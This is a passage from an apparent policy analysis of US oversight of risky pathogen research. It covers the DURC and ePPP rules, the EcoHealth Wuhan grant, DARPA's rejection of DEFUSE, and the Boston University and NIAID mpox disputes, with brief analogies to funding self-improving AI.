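A list is easy to apply. Anyone can check whether a laboratory works with Ebola virus, and two universities should reach the same answer. But a list leaves things out. The 15 agents in the 2014 policy did not include the coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS, yet the government paused funding for certain experiments on both three weeks after releasing the policy. The policy also did not cover SARS-CoV-2 when it appeared.

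All 15 agents on the DURC list come from the longer select agent list, and anyone who possesses a select agent has legal duties. HHS officials told GAO for its 2023 audit that adding SARS-CoV-2 to the select agent list would have burdened testing and treatment centres with reports and inspections during the pandemic. The law let HHS waive those duties for no more than 60 days. The DURC list affects only research, so the government could probably have added the virus there without burdening hospitals.

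One commenter on the 2013 draft proposed dropping the list and reviewing any research with one of the seven effects. That would have covered new pathogens automatically, but 11 of the 18 comments about expanding the scope favored the proposed version or a narrower one. OSTP kept the list because this kind of review was new to many institutions, and said it would consider expanding the policy later.

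The biosafety staff at the 2024 workshop in Reno described possible problems with definitions. One told Gillum and colleagues that researchers at their university changed the host range of ordinary laboratory microbes "all the time", and worried about having to review every strain of E. coli on campus. Another asked about the phrase "directly misapplied", "How on earth are you defining 'directly'?" Participants were also wary of lists. One said that people need a list for guidance, but that anything left off it becomes "automatically okay".

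Reviewing only research that involves a listed agent and could produce a listed effect keeps the number of reviews down. This excludes routine work with dangerous agents and routine changes to harmless ones, but it also excludes dangerous changes to unlisted viruses. Epstein notes that the policy would have covered the H5N1 experiments of 2011, but this is a weak test, since the government wrote it with those experiments in mind.

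A funder of self-improving AI would find it hard to list the items that trigger review, because an AI agent that looks for better training methods may use the same chips, code and base models as one that writes tax software. The funder would have to rely mainly on effects, the part of the DURC trigger that universities found most open to interpretation.

### The 2024 attempt to combine the two

The unified policy of May 2024 put both kinds of trigger in one document. Its first category kept DURC's combination of listed agents and effects but extended the list to all select agents and some other dangerous pathogens. The second replaced ePPPs with "pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential", defined by what the pathogen could do. Researchers and their institutions were to do the first screening for both categories, so university committees would have had to look for pandemic risks as well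 as misuse.

OSTP also rewrote the definition of DURC. It shortened "broad potential consequences" to "potential consequences", which may have brought in smaller threats. The older policies covered results that someone could "directly" misapply. *Mapping variation in dual use risk assessments of synthetic biology projects* quotes the new wording as "with no, or only minor, modification". This wording was meant to be more exact, but a participant at Reno asked what counted as a minor modification. Another thought the 2017 definition of a potential pandemic pathogen had been "more clear-cut" than the new one.

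Some of the confusion may have come from OSTP's wording of the policy. For example, the agent list should have ruled out most of the E. coli work that worried one participant. Others complained to Gillum and colleagues about long, repeated phrases. But a clearer text would not have answered every question. One participant admitted that before the recent outbreaks they would not have considered mpox a potential pandemic pathogen.

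Universities had a year to prepare, but in October 2024 they were still waiting for instructions from the funding agencies. One participant said that their biosafety committee had stopped preparing until the instructions arrived. Another did not know whether they would have to go back over about 200 existing protocols.

President Trump signed the order against the policy on 5 May 2025, the day before it was due to take effect. Gillum and colleagues say the order rescinded the policy, while GAO says it told OSTP to revise or replace it. Either way, universities never had a settled period in which to try it. The evidence from Reno covers how people read and prepared for the rules, so it cannot show whether the combined trigger would have found more dangerous research.

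### How institutions differed

The evidence about the older rules is better. *Bridging biosafety and biosecurity gaps* (Gillum, Tran and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of biosafety and biosecurity staff conducted shortly before OSTP issued the unified policy. The earlier figure of 63 respondents whose institutions might generate ePPPs comes from this survey. It was sent to 1,096 people and 541 responded, though many skipped questions. Of the 407 who answered a question about DURC, 126 said their workplace did research covered by the policy, 231 said it did not, and 50 did not know.

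Institutions differed in how far they went beyond the required reviews. In the academic group, 93 of 180 respondents said that their institution also reviewed experiments outside the policy's list of agents and effects, compared with 12 of 44 at for-profit institutions. The share rose with the number of staff handling biosafety and biosecurity, from 20% with one person to 45% with two and 56% with five or more. The policy allows but does not require these extra reviews, so the same experiment could go before a committee at one university and not at another.

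Larger teams were also more common at institutions that did DURC, so some of the difference may reflect the research rather than the staffing. The survey asked people about their own workplaces. The best test of consistency would be to give two committees the same project and see whether they agreed, but the survey did not do this.

The survey reports ratings of financial support rather than dollar amounts. Academic respondents rated support for DURC oversight at 2.13 out of 5 and support for ePPP oversight at 1.83. They rated support for select agent oversight, which is legally required, at 2.87. Gillum and colleagues think stretched staff may give DURC and ePPP work less attention as a result. Academic respondents rated the DURC policy's effect on research at 3.00, the midpoint between extremely negative and extremely positive, so most of them did not seem to think it was doing much damage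 to science.

Respondents also doubted that the policies did much good. Across all institutions, they rated the DURC policy 2.80 out of 5 for reducing risk and the ePPP policy 2.65. Some participants at the later Reno workshop feared that the new rules would only add paperwork. One predicted that principal investigators would "become wordsmiths" and learn to describe their experiments in ways that avoided review. This is a particular danger when review starts with the researcher's own account of the work.

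### What HHS told the public

In its 2026 report, GAO found that HHS agencies' written procedures for reviewing pathogen research were generally consistent with federal biosafety guidance, but it did not check whether the agencies followed them. Outsiders can't easily check either, because the agencies share many of the review results only within the government. In December 2024, for example, they sent the White House the outcomes of their reviews of dual-use research of concern and the measures they had taken to reduce risks, but did not publish either.

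FDA officials said they did not publish this information because nobody required them to. ASPR and NIH officials pointed out that their websites already explain some of their procedures. But officials at ASPR and CDC supported releasing more information, including how many projects the agencies reviewed and how many they turned down because of the risks. CDC officials cautioned that some details could be proprietary or raise security concerns.

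Totals of this kind would reveal little about any single experiment, and the Federal Select Agent Program already publishes them. Its annual report gives the number of restricted experiments it reviewed and how many it approved or denied. Since June 2025, NIH has also required the institutions it funds for recombinant DNA work to post the minutes of their biosafety committee meetings, and NIH now publishes the committees' rosters. The minutes may cover DURC decisions if the biosafety committee also reviews DURC, but the 2014 policy lets a university use a separate committee for that.

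GAO recommended that HHS regularly publish the outcomes of its risk reviews, the steps taken to reduce risks, and the total number of higher-risk projects. HHS neither agreed nor disagreed, but replied that it had suspended all "dangerous gain-of-function research" until a new policy was ready, and that it would then be transparent about the scope of such research and what it did about the risks. GAO lists the recommendation as open.

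## The Wuhan coronavirus grant and the proposal DARPA rejected

In the most disputed US case, the funder asked the grantee whether the research fell under the rules. EcoHealth Alliance, a New York non-profit that studied how animal diseases reach people, asked two federal agencies to fund work on altered bat coronaviruses. NIAID funded the work and limited how well the viruses could grow. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's research arm, rejected a later, larger proposal.

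EcoHealth's partner was the Wuhan Institute of Virology, so the NIAID grant became part of the continuing argument over the origin of COVID-19. The House Oversight Committee's *HHS Formally Debars EcoHealth Alliance, Dr. Peter Daszak* calls a laboratory incident the most likely origin, while NIH told government auditors that it did not believe the disputed experiments were connected to the pandemic. The lessons for oversight do not depend on the answer, because the reporting failures are equally serious wherever the virus came from.

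### The 2016 exchange over the funding pause

NIAID awarded the five-year grant, "Understanding the Risk of Bat Coronavirus Emergence", on 27 May 2014. EcoHealth's president, Peter Daszak, led the project, and EcoHealth passed some of the money to the Wuhan institute through a subaward, an agreement under which a grantee pays another organisation to do part of the work. HHS's *Action Referral Memorandum* (2025), which sets out the government's eventual case against EcoHealth, says that the grant's conditions also bound the Wuhan institute. But EcoHealth was responsible to NIH for the whole project.

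The government paused funding for some coronavirus experiments in October 2014. EcoHealth's second annual progress report, filed on 13 May 2016, led NIAID to think that the pause might cover the project. In a letter dated 28 May, four days before the next year's funding was due to start, NIAID (2016) told EcoHealth that it could not release the money until the two sides had settled whether the pause applied. NIAID was concerned about the part of the project that tested predictions about how coronaviruses move between species. For that part, the researchers planned to make chimeric viruses, which combine parts of more than one virus.

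NIAID gave EcoHealth 15 days to send its own "determination" of whether the work fell under the pause, with a detailed explanation. If it did, EcoHealth could redesign the experiments or drop them and renegotiate the budget. The researchers had already created two chimeric SARS-like viruses mentioned in the progress report, and the letter also asked about these, including when they were made.

EcoHealth replied on 8 June that the planned viruses were highly unlikely to be dangerous. It also offered a safeguard: if a virus grew much better than expected, the researchers would stop working with it, tell NIAID and help decide what to do next. NIAID's internal committee on such research had the grant on its agenda for 17 June. On 7 July NIAID concluded that the pause did not apply, and it made the safeguard a requirement.

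Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist at Rutgers University and a prominent critic of this research, told Kerr (2021) that NIH had "in effect, delegated to EcoHealth Alliance the authority" to decide whether its own work was gain-of-function research. That is partly fair, because NIAID asked EcoHealth for a determination and the idea for the safeguard came from EcoHealth. But NIAID officials also went back to the original application before reaching their own conclusion, according to the HHS Office of Inspector General's audit of the grants, *The National Institutes of Health and EcoHealth Alliance Did Not Effectively Monitor* (2023). This check was weak because EcoHealth had written the application too. The *Letter to Dr. Lawrence Tabak* (2022), which critics addressed to NIH's acting director, adds that EcoHealth never specified how it would judge the harmfulness of the viruses in an animal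 experiment, and that NIH did not ask.

### The growth limit

The limit was one "log", which means a tenfold increase. The condition resembled the performance limit that a funder might set for a self-improving AI agent. But its wording changed almost every year, as the notices quoted or described by HHS show:

| Notice of award | Growth compared with | What EcoHealth had to do above the limit |
|---|---|---|
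| 2016 | The "parental backbone strain", the virus the researchers had built on | Stop all experiments with the virus and send the data to NIAID and the Wuhan institute's biosafety committee |
| May 2017 | No comparison, because NIAID left the condition out by mistake | Nothing stated |
| June 2018 | "Wild type strains" | Notify NIAID immediately, after which further work might need HHS review |
| July 2019 (renewal) | No comparison, because NIAID decided that the condition was unnecessary | Nothing stated |

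The HHS Office of Inspector General dates the first version to a notice of 22 July 2016, but HHS quotes it from a revised notice of 30 November.

The 2018 wording was weaker in that it no longer required the researchers to stop. It also changed the comparison from the parent virus to "wild type strains", without naming any. This change could matter a great deal, because a chimeric virus might grow far better than the bat virus it came from but no better than the virus that caused SARS in people.

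NIH told the auditors that it used a tenfold increase in viral growth as a signal to re-examine a project's aims and safety measures. A virus that multiplies faster in an experiment does not necessarily spread more easily or make people sicker, so exceeding the limit would not have proved that the researchers had made an ePPP. It should still have prompted a discussion of whether they had.

### The decisions not to refer

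When HHS adopted P3CO, NIAID checked the grant again and told EcoHealth on 5 July 2018 that the experiments did not need departmental review. It had already put the new growth condition into that year's award. In 2019 it renewed the grant for work on more distantly related animal viruses and again decided that P3CO did not apply.

NIAID handled a second EcoHealth grant, for research on emerging viruses in Southeast Asia, in much the same way. On 30 April 2020, staff noticed a reference in the application to possible ePPPs. They asked EcoHealth about it the next day, got an answer on 5 May and decided two days later that no further action was needed. They thought that might change, so they suggested a special condition, and the award that June required EcoHealth to stop work and notify NIAID if the experiments had certain results. Staff never sent the application to NIAID's own review committee,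 despite the institute's instruction to err on the side of inclusion.

This kind of condition was meant to handle surprises after the award, but NIAID also used it to settle doubts that a review could have examined beforehand. U.S. Right to Know's *NIH committee green-lighted Wuhan coronavirus experiments despite concerns, emails show* describes emails suggesting that committee members debated whether a proposal for coronavirus work in Wuhan needed stricter scrutiny. The group says they "relied on assumptions" instead of checking more deeply. U.S. Right to Know campaigns against this research, so this is a critic's reading, but the auditors' account of the 2020 grant also shows officials settling a doubt informally and within days.

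### The late report

The fifth year of EcoHealth's coronavirus grant ended in May 2019, and the report on that year was due by the end of September. EcoHealth started a draft in NIH's online system in July 2019 but did not submit it until 3 August 2021, eleven days after NIH asked for it. HHS policy required NIH to follow up on a missing report within 30 days, but the auditors found no sign that NIH had done so for almost two years.

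NIH was paying close attention to the grant for much of that time. On 19 April 2020 it ordered EcoHealth to stop sending money to the Wuhan institute, citing allegations that the institute had released the virus that causes COVID-19. Five days later it terminated the whole grant "for convenience". The HHS Office of Inspector General found that this was not a valid reason under the regulations, and that NIH had failed to tell EcoHealth about its right to appeal. EcoHealth appealed anyway, and in July NIH reinstated the grant but suspended it in the same letter over biosafety concerns in Wuhan. NIH wrote to EcoHealth again in October 2020 and April 2021, but the auditors found no evidence that it mentioned the missing report until July 2021.

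EcoHealth said that NIH's system had locked it out once the grant was renewed, and that NIH had not returned its calls. NIH's computer logs showed no lockout. According to a congressional report cited by HHS, EcoHealth had used the system on 72 days between July 2019 and July 2021. Daszak had given a different explanation in an October 2021 email, writing that after the renewal "we assumed we didn't need to" file. EcoHealth could also reach NIAID's grants staff by email. White Coat Waste Project's *Gain of function communications between EcoHealth Alliance and NIAID* includes a 17 July 2019 exchange about overhead rates in which the two sides answered each other within hours.

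### The disputed experiment

When NIH finally read the report, it concluded that one experiment in Wuhan had probably exceeded the growth limit. EcoHealth disagreed on several points. It said that:

- the experiment was the same one it had described in its fourth-year report, in April 2018, so NIH already knew about it;
- the researchers had measured the virus's genetic material, which also comes from dead or incomplete virus, and had not measured live virus;
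- the difference appeared only early in the experiment and had gone by the end;
- the experiment used few mice, and nobody had repeated it.

The measurement argument is a reasonable scientific objection, but EcoHealth had described one virus in its own report as showing "an increasing viral titer", a term that normally refers to live virus. NIH's experts compared the two annual reports and thought they more likely than not described different experiments. The auditors, who did not assess the science themselves, recorded the more cautious position that NIH could not tell whether they did.

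To settle the matter, NIH asked EcoHealth in November 2021 for the original laboratory notebooks and electronic files. EcoHealth did not have them, so it forwarded the request to Wuhan but got no answer. The same thing happened when NIH asked again in January 2022. Daszak instead telephoned the project's lead scientist in Wuhan, who assured him that the experiments were the same.

Even if EcoHealth was right about the date, the events reflect badly on both it and NIAID. Including a result in an annual report is not immediate notification, as the auditors agreed. The experiment would have taken place in the fourth year, when NIAID had accidentally left the condition out of the award notice, but HHS treats the condition as having applied throughout, and EcoHealth had NIAID's letter from 2016. NIAID would also have had the results since April 2018, before it decided that the project did not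 need P3CO review. EcoHealth says it discussed the fourth-year report with NIH by telephone that July and that nobody objected to the results.

EcoHealth also argued that the award notice did not use the phrase "immediately notify". This was a weak defence, because the 2018 notice told it to "notify" two NIAID officials "immediately". Its argument that NIH had never set a deadline was stronger. The HHS Office of Inspector General also found that NIH had not clearly explained how or when to give the notice.

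### The audit and the debarments

The Inspector General's audit, published in January 2023, covered three NIH awards to EcoHealth worth about $8 million. The Inspector General found that NIH had "missed opportunities to more effectively monitor research" and that EcoHealth had spent $89,171 improperly. EcoHealth repaid the money while disputing some of the findings, and pointed out that the sum was only about 1% of the awards. The more important recommendations were that NIH define "immediate notification", monitor foreign subawards more closely, and check whether NIAID staff were erring on the side of inclusion.

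NIH agreed or generally agreed with all nine recommendations addressed to it. It promised that within 90 days of the audit it would define immediate notification and set a timeline for it. On referrals, it pointed to the review of P3CO that NSABB was already carrying out. It had ended the Wuhan subaward in August 2022 and told EcoHealth to file reports twice a year and inspect its subrecipients' laboratories every six months.

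HHS suspended the Wuhan institute from federal funding in July 2023 and, when the institute did not respond, debarred it that September for ten years. Debarment makes an organisation ineligible for new federal awards across the executive branch, unless an agency head grants an exception. In a report published on 1 May 2024, a House subcommittee accused EcoHealth of failing to report excessive virus growth (U.S. House of Representatives, 2024). Two weeks later, HHS cut EcoHealth off from new awards in its *Notice of Suspension and Proposed Debarment of EcoHealth Alliance, Inc* (2024). HHS suspended Daszak on 21 May, according to an *Action Referral Memorandum* (2025) on his case.

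EcoHealth's board dismissed Daszak in January 2025. EcoHealth told HHS that it had new leadership and stricter reporting rules, would accept an independent monitor, and would no longer conduct or fund research on recombinant viruses. The HHS official deciding the case replied that the changes "came too late" and, on 17 January, debarred EcoHealth for five years from the date of its suspension, although the usual maximum is three.

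Members of both parties in Congress supported the case against EcoHealth. Democrats on the House subcommittee wrote in the title of one report that EcoHealth "did not cause the COVID-19 pandemic but did engage in questionable professional conduct". According to HHS's summary of their later report, they found that EcoHealth had not adequately monitored virus growth in Wuhan and that the fourth-year and fifth-year results both arguably exceeded the limit.

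### Did the work meet the official definitions?

None of these penalties depended on whether the research met the official definition of gain-of-function. HHS based the debarment on the late report, the missing notebooks, the failure to notify NIAID and statements it considered untrue. The Inspector General explicitly declined to address the definitions.

NIAID did not expect the chimeric viruses to be more harmful or more transmissible in mammals, so it concluded that the 2014 pause did not apply. It also decided that the work did not meet the narrower P3CO definition. EcoHealth agreed and later argued that the Wuhan results, properly understood, did not show enhanced growth.

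Critics reply that researchers who build new viruses to find out whether they can infect people cannot be confident that the viruses will be harmless. Ebright thought the safeguard broke the rules because it allowed up to a tenfold increase in growth before anyone had to stop. Critics could also ask why NIAID needed a limit if it did not expect the viruses to grow better. A result can be unlikely enough to fall outside the definition and still be worth guarding against, but officials can make that distinction only if they know how unlikely the result has to be, and HHS never told them.

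Much of the dispute is about which virus the new one should be compared with. In its letter of May 2016, NIAID asked whether the chimeric viruses would be more dangerous than the natural SARS and MERS viruses, which were already known to kill people. NIAID's growth limit compared them with the parent virus instead. A bat virus that gained the ability to make people ill, but remained milder than SARS, would pass the test in the letter and might well break the limit. The two sides could therefore agree about every result in the Wuhan notebooks and still disagree about whether the work was gain-of-function research, if one side counted any new ability and the other applied the letter's test.

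### How DARPA handled DEFUSE

In January 2018 DARPA held a meeting for possible applicants to PREEMPT, a programme on preventing outbreaks of new diseases. According to the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's *Letter to DARPA* (2024), Daszak pitched a project called DEFUSE there to officials from many federal agencies. In March EcoHealth submitted the full proposal, which requested $14.2 million to sample bats in Asia, build altered SARS-related bat coronaviruses and assess whether they could cause a SARS-like disease.

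EcoHealth Alliance's proposal, *Project DEFUSE*, describes the viruses the researchers planned to build on as "exempt from dual-use and gain of function concerns" because they were bat viruses and not the SARS virus itself. A similar argument had succeeded at NIAID two years earlier, but a DARPA official did not accept it. Marshall's *Letter to IC OIG* (2024), a US senator's request for Defense Department records, reproduces the official's assessment. The official noted that the team had discussed some risks to public health and animals but had not addressed those of gain-of-function research or DURC, and thought the project potentially involved both. If DARPA funded it, the team would need a plan for reducing the dual-use risks.

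The Washington Examiner headline *Daszak's coronavirus grant was rejected by Pentagon over 'gain of function' concerns* goes further than the assessment supports. The official wrote "for the above reasons I am not currently recommending funding", and raised the gain-of-function problem only afterwards, as something to fix if the project went ahead. The official also found several parts of the proposal of "great interest" and potentially worth funding if more money became available. *Rejection of DEFUSE Project Proposal*, a summary of the decision, likewise describes a risk plan as a condition for funding those parts. DARPA might have paid for some of the work with better safeguards, as NIAID did.

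DARPA may also have been working under stricter rules. According to Epstein, only HHS adopted a P3CO policy, so the 2014 pause still applied to the Defense Department in 2018. If officials had decided that DEFUSE would make a SARS virus more harmful or more transmissible, the pause would have blocked funding for those experiments. The official instead proposed a DURC plan, even though the SARS virus was not on the list of DURC agents and the dual-use policies did not require a plan. This shows that a reviewer can ask for a risk plan without first deciding whether the project meets a definition.

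The DARPA decision was also easier to make, because DARPA was choosing among new proposals and could decline, while NIAID had been funding its grant for two years and was holding up money that the researchers expected within days. A better comparison is how each funder responded to the claim that the work was exempt. NIAID asked EcoHealth to explain why the pause did not apply and found the explanation convincing. The DARPA official treated the lack of a risk assessment as a fault in the proposal.

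DARPA could refuse only its own money, and nothing in the assessment suggests that it could stop the team from seeking funding elsewhere. U.S. Right to Know's *American scientists misled Pentagon on research at the Wuhan Institute of Virology* says that questions remain about whether researchers later did the work with other money, but it offers no proof that they did.

### Why the oversight failed

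The narrow definition explains why HHS never reviewed the coronavirus grant. A broader definition might have brought in outside reviewers in 2018, and they might have asked for clearer conditions or better access to records. But it would not have made EcoHealth file its report on time or NIH notice that the report was missing.

The review also lacked independence. NIAID's letter questioning the project came from the programme officer and the grants specialist who managed it, both of whom worked for the institute that had chosen to fund the research. They raised the concern and held back the money, so they were not simply protecting the grant. But no independent reviewer examined the question at the time, so it is impossible to know whether one would have reached a different answer.

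A more basic weakness of the growth limit was that NIAID relied on the researchers to report when they had exceeded it. The Wuhan institute ran the experiments and sent its results to EcoHealth, which was supposed to alert NIAID. Both had a reason to treat an ambiguous result as within the limit, since reporting it could delay the work. EcoHealth never sent a separate notice because, according to the auditors, it thought the annual reports were enough. An AI funder would have the same problem enforcing a limit on an agent's performance unless the funder ran the tests itself or received the results directly.

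The subaward made checking harder because, under federal rules, NIH supervises the grantee and the grantee supervises its partners. EcoHealth staff met Wuhan staff at least 20 times between 2014 and 2019, and the institute cooperated for several years but stopped after the outbreak. EcoHealth blamed political tension between China and the United States, and noted that NIH had cut off the institute's money 18 months before asking for the notebooks. By then, neither NIH nor EcoHealth had payments left to withhold.

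It is unclear whether EcoHealth had a contractual right to the records. The auditors say its subaward agreements allowed it to examine them, but NIH said in August 2022 that the Wuhan agreement lacked the required access clause. More generally, NIH had not received 81 of 109 required annual audit reports from a group of foreign grant recipients, according to a later finding reported by The Washington Times (2023). The government has since restricted funding for some high-risk research abroad.

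Slow enforcement made these problems worse. NIH gave EcoHealth two new awards in June and September 2020, when the fifth-year report was overdue and the two were in dispute over the coronavirus grant. HHS suspended EcoHealth only after the report was more than four and a half years late. The penalty was severe for a non-profit that depended heavily on government money. It also covered federal contracts, so a similar penalty could matter to an AI company that takes no research grants but sells to the government.

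## The Boston University and NIAID mpox disputes

EcoHealth's disputed experiment was part of a project that NIAID had agreed to fund. In two later cases, people disagreed about whether the researchers needed a funder's clearance at all. Boston University scientists made a hybrid coronavirus with money the university said was its own, and a NIAID scientist described plans to run an mpox experiment in the institute's laboratories. Critics saw both as ways around federal review.

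### Three things people call evasion

The word "evasion" can mean that a rule applied and the researchers broke it, as EcoHealth did when it filed a report almost two years late. Critics also use it when someone checks a project against a narrow definition and decides it doesn't qualify, as NIAID did when it ruled that EcoHealth's viruses did not need P3CO review. In other cases no rule covers the work, because of who funds it or which organism it uses, so nobody has to check it.

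Each problem needs a different solution. Better enforcement helps when researchers break rules. If the rule is too narrow, the government can widen the definition or have someone more independent apply it. Neither approach would help with research that falls outside the rules altogether, which the government could cover only with a rule that depends on something other than its own funding.

### The Boston University coronavirus

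In October 2022, scientists at Boston University's National Emerging Infectious Diseases Laboratories posted a draft paper on why the Omicron variant seemed to make people less sick than the original coronavirus. GAO describes the work as creating a chimera, or hybrid, from two strains of SARS-CoV-2. The Daily Mail reported that the laboratory had "created a new deadly COVID strain". The university called the coverage "false and inaccurate" and said that the research had made the virus less dangerous. A hybrid can be milder than one parent strain and more harmful than the other, so this defence depends on which strain the university was using for comparison.

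The argument about clearance began with a report by the health news site STAT. According to Live Science's *Lab-made COVID-19 hybrid sparks controversy*, STAT reported that the researchers had not cleared the work with NIAID, one of the study's funders, or told the institute that the experiments might create an ePPP. Offord's *US Agency to Look into Project on Modified Coronavirus* reports that NIAID had not known the work involved a chimeric strain.

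The university replied that it had paid for the experiments itself. Branswell (2022) reported in *BU lab wasn't required to clear potentially controversial study with NIH* that the laboratory's director, Ronald Corley, said it had not cleared the experiments with NIH because NIH had not funded them. Corley also conceded to STAT that the guidelines were not completely clear.

An NIH spokesperson supported the university's account of the funding, telling GBH News (2022) that NIAID had neither reviewed nor funded the experiments. The spokesperson added that NIH was looking into whether the research met its standards for review. If NIAID paid for none of the work, it probably had nothing to refer to HHS, since the P3CO framework covered only proposals for HHS funding. NIAID would have had a stronger complaint if one of its grants had supported part of the study.

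NIH then asked the university how the researchers had cited their funding. According to The Brink's *BU Responds to NIH Funding Clarification Request after False Stories*, the university confirmed that it had funded the study and said the researchers would update the paper's citations. It also promised its researchers clearer advice on acknowledging grants, and said that NIH's questions "had nothing to do with the safety or science" of the study. On this account, the inquiry ended with a funding correction and no ruling on whether the chimera was an ePPP.

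The other federal rules did not cover the experiment either. CDC had added some coronavirus hybrids to the select agent list the year before, but only those combining SARS-CoV-2 with the original SARS virus, according to GAO. The DURC policy did not apply because SARS-CoV-2 was not on its list of agents.

The university's biosafety committee and the Boston Public Health Commission both approved the experiment. The committee includes local residents with no connection to the university, which the DURC policy does not require. The commission's approval is also a useful model because the commission was not funding the work, so it could review an experiment that NIAID had no part in. But the university's statements are about safety, and P3CO reviewers would also have had to ask whether the benefits justified the risks and whether a safer method could answer the same question.

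On the available evidence, the Boston study did not break the federal rules because it fell outside them. This conclusion depends on the university's account of the funding, which NIH's statement supports. Yet the researchers credited NIAID in their paper, which shows how hard it can be to tell who paid for an experiment. A laboratory with several grants may use the same staff, equipment and stored viruses for many projects. It could also pay for its riskiest experiment from its own budget and leave the rest on a federal grant, although there is no evidence that Boston University did this to avoid review.

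AI projects could raise the same problem. A university might train a model on computers bought with a federal grant, then use a company's money for experiments in which the model improves itself. A funder could reduce the ambiguity by applying its conditions to any work that uses the equipment or the model, no matter who pays for it.

### The mpox experiment at NIAID

NIAID runs its own laboratories as well as funding universities. In September 2022 one of its virologists, Bernard Moss, spoke to the journal Science about research on the two main types, or clades, of the mpox virus. GAO gives a fatality rate of 10% for clade I, which is a select agent. Clade II, which caused the 2022 outbreak, is milder and is not a select agent. Moss's team had already moved clade II genes into clade I to see whether they made it less dangerous, and Moss said the team also planned to move clade I genes into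 clade II.

Several outside scientists thought the reverse experiment should go through P3CO review. That autumn, Republicans on the House Energy and Commerce Committee asked NIH whether anyone had referred the experiment and, if not, why not (*E&C Republicans Question NIH Over Experiment Using More Lethal Monkeypox Virus*, 2022). They also said that an HHS letter had implicitly confirmed that the department's review group had been inactive since 2019. That fits the list of reviews, which has nothing between the 2019 referral and the one in 2024.

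#### What the House committee found

HHS and NIH told the House Energy and Commerce Committee that the experiment had never been "formally proposed" or "planned". The committee's *E&C Republicans Press HHS and NIH over Withheld Documents* (2024) lists three sets of misleading statements from 2023: an April letter from HHS, a June letter from Moss, and written statements by Moss and two other officials at a September briefing. But minutes of a 30 June 2015 meeting showed that NIH's biosafety committee had approved the project.

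HHS acknowledged the approval in a March 2024 letter, and committee staff from both parties saw the documents the next day. In an interim report published that June, the Republican staff accused the health agencies of having "repeatedly obstructed and misled the Committee" and called their conduct "potentially criminal", according to The Hill's *House GOP says health officials misled investigation of mpox research*. Axios (2024) also reports that HHS admitted the approval only after repeated denials.

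HHS answered that the experiment "was never conducted, which the committee knows" and that the committee was "looking for an issue where there isn't one". The staff replied that they had seen no evidence for this. The Washington Examiner's *House Republicans accuse HHS of lying about lethal mpox project* says NIAID had not produced laboratory notebooks or other records from the time showing that the team had dropped the project. NIH may well have approved an experiment that nobody ever did. But HHS was asking the committee to accept this on trust after giving it wrong information about the approval.

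U.S. Right to Know's *Fauci's institute hid mpox gain-of-function plans from Congress and the media* reports that the team also had a second approval, under the select agent rules, for a hybrid of the two clades. That approval lasted until May 2023, seven months into the investigation. It does not prove that anyone made the virus, but it makes it harder to believe NIAID's suggestion that Moss had only been thinking aloud to a reporter.

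#### What the biosafety committee had approved

The scope of the 2015 approval is uncertain. Awesome Capital's *Feds lied about virus research more dangerous than COVID, GOP lawmakers say* (2024), a blog's copy of a Just the News article, has the most detail. It says the biosafety committee approved a "bidirectional" approach, which suggests moving genes both ways. But a footnote in the House staff's report says it is unclear whether the team had permission to alter clade II viruses.

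The choice of clade II virus also mattered. NIAID told Science that the planned work would use a sample from a 2003 cluster of US cases that had not spread between people. That virus is now classified as clade IIa, while the 2022 outbreak came from clade IIb. Jocelyn Kaiser, a reporter at Science, told Just the News that the biosafety committee's reviews in 2015 and 2018 would have been for clade IIa. But soon after NIAID's statement, Moss's team wrote in a draft paper that it planned to extend the research to clade IIb, "pending institutional approval".

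The team was therefore proposing to ask before it switched viruses, as researchers should. Still, the case shows how work can move away from what a committee approved. In 2015 nobody knew which mpox virus would cause an international outbreak in 2022. After the outbreak, a similar experiment on the virus that caused it became more interesting to scientists and possibly more dangerous.

The gene-transfer work would have been hard to notice in public records. According to a letter to NIH from the House Energy and Commerce Committee (2023), the project's abstract omitted the work because it was one of many experiments in a large project with a 30-line summary. A funder of AI research could face the same difficulty if a proposal described a general programme on coding agents and the team later had the agents work on improving themselves.

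#### Whether P3CO applied

No department-level review covered mpox when the institutional biosafety committee (IBC) first approved the project. P3CO did not yet exist, and the 2014 funding pause applied only to influenza, SARS and MERS. The IBC reviewed the proposal again in 2018 and decided that the new P3CO framework did not cover it. According to HHS, the researchers said at the time that they would "not conduct this experiment without further discussions with the IBC".

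The House staff thought the timing of this promise suggested that the researchers were worried about P3CO. They may be right, but a cautious team with no immediate plans might have made the same promise. Awesome Capital quotes only part of the exchange, and that part does not explain why the biosafety committee thought the framework did not apply.

The Washington Examiner's explanation is that mpox does not count as a pathogen with pandemic potential. But P3CO's test applied to the altered virus, not the starting organism. According to U.S. Right to Know, the House report estimated that the hybrid could have killed up to 15% of those infected, with each patient infecting up to 2.4 others on average.

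Those figures are upper estimates of what the virus might have kept from its two parents. They would be a strong reason for referral if they were a realistic forecast, but the biosafety committee could have thought such a result possible without thinking it "reasonably anticipated", a phrase that HHS never defined.

Assuming the experiment never took place, the record best supports the charge that NIAID's scientists stayed within a narrow rule. They submitted the work for review, and a committee decided that P3CO did not apply. The false statements to Congress are more serious, but they concern the duty to answer investigators truthfully, not the rules on pathogen research. Notebooks showing that the team ran the experiment without returning to the biosafety committee would mean that the researchers had broken their own commitment.

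### When an agency reviews its own laboratories

In the mpox case, NIH employed the researchers, paid for their work and ran the committee that approved it. University biosafety committees also review their colleagues' work, but a university that wants federal money needs an outside agency to agree to fund the work, and NIH's scientists had no outside funder.

P3CO applied to NIH's own laboratories as well as its grants, but HHS would review an in-house project only if NIH referred it. In January 2023, GAO judged the screening independent, noting that the NIH committee for in-house projects drew its members from several NIH offices and institutes. But NIH did not tell that committee to look for ePPPs until September 2022, four years after the biosafety committee's decision on mpox.

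The House Republicans judged NIH more harshly than GAO did. They wrote that NIAID "cannot be trusted to oversee its own research of pathogens" and called the arrangement an inherent conflict of interest. GAO had examined how the committees were set up, more than a year before HHS acknowledged the 2015 approval, whereas the House staff drew on how officials behaved when outsiders asked about a particular experiment. Even if a committee is properly separate from the researchers, it can still belong to an agency whose officials want to avoid embarrassment.

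The staff report proposed taking the final decision away from NIH and NIAID. ASCP's *House Republicans Pushing To Crack Down On "Gain-Of-Function" Research By NIH* (2024), a summary of STAT's coverage, says a "wholly independent" body would take over and publish reports of its decisions. U.S. Right to Know adds that the staff wanted a community board, like those at the highest-security laboratories, to give the public a say. The Washington Examiner mentions the office of the HHS secretary as another option. That would take the decision away from the institute doing the research but leave it in the department that had misinformed the committee. A government laboratory that built self-improving AI would need outside reviewers for the same reason.

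### Research without federal money

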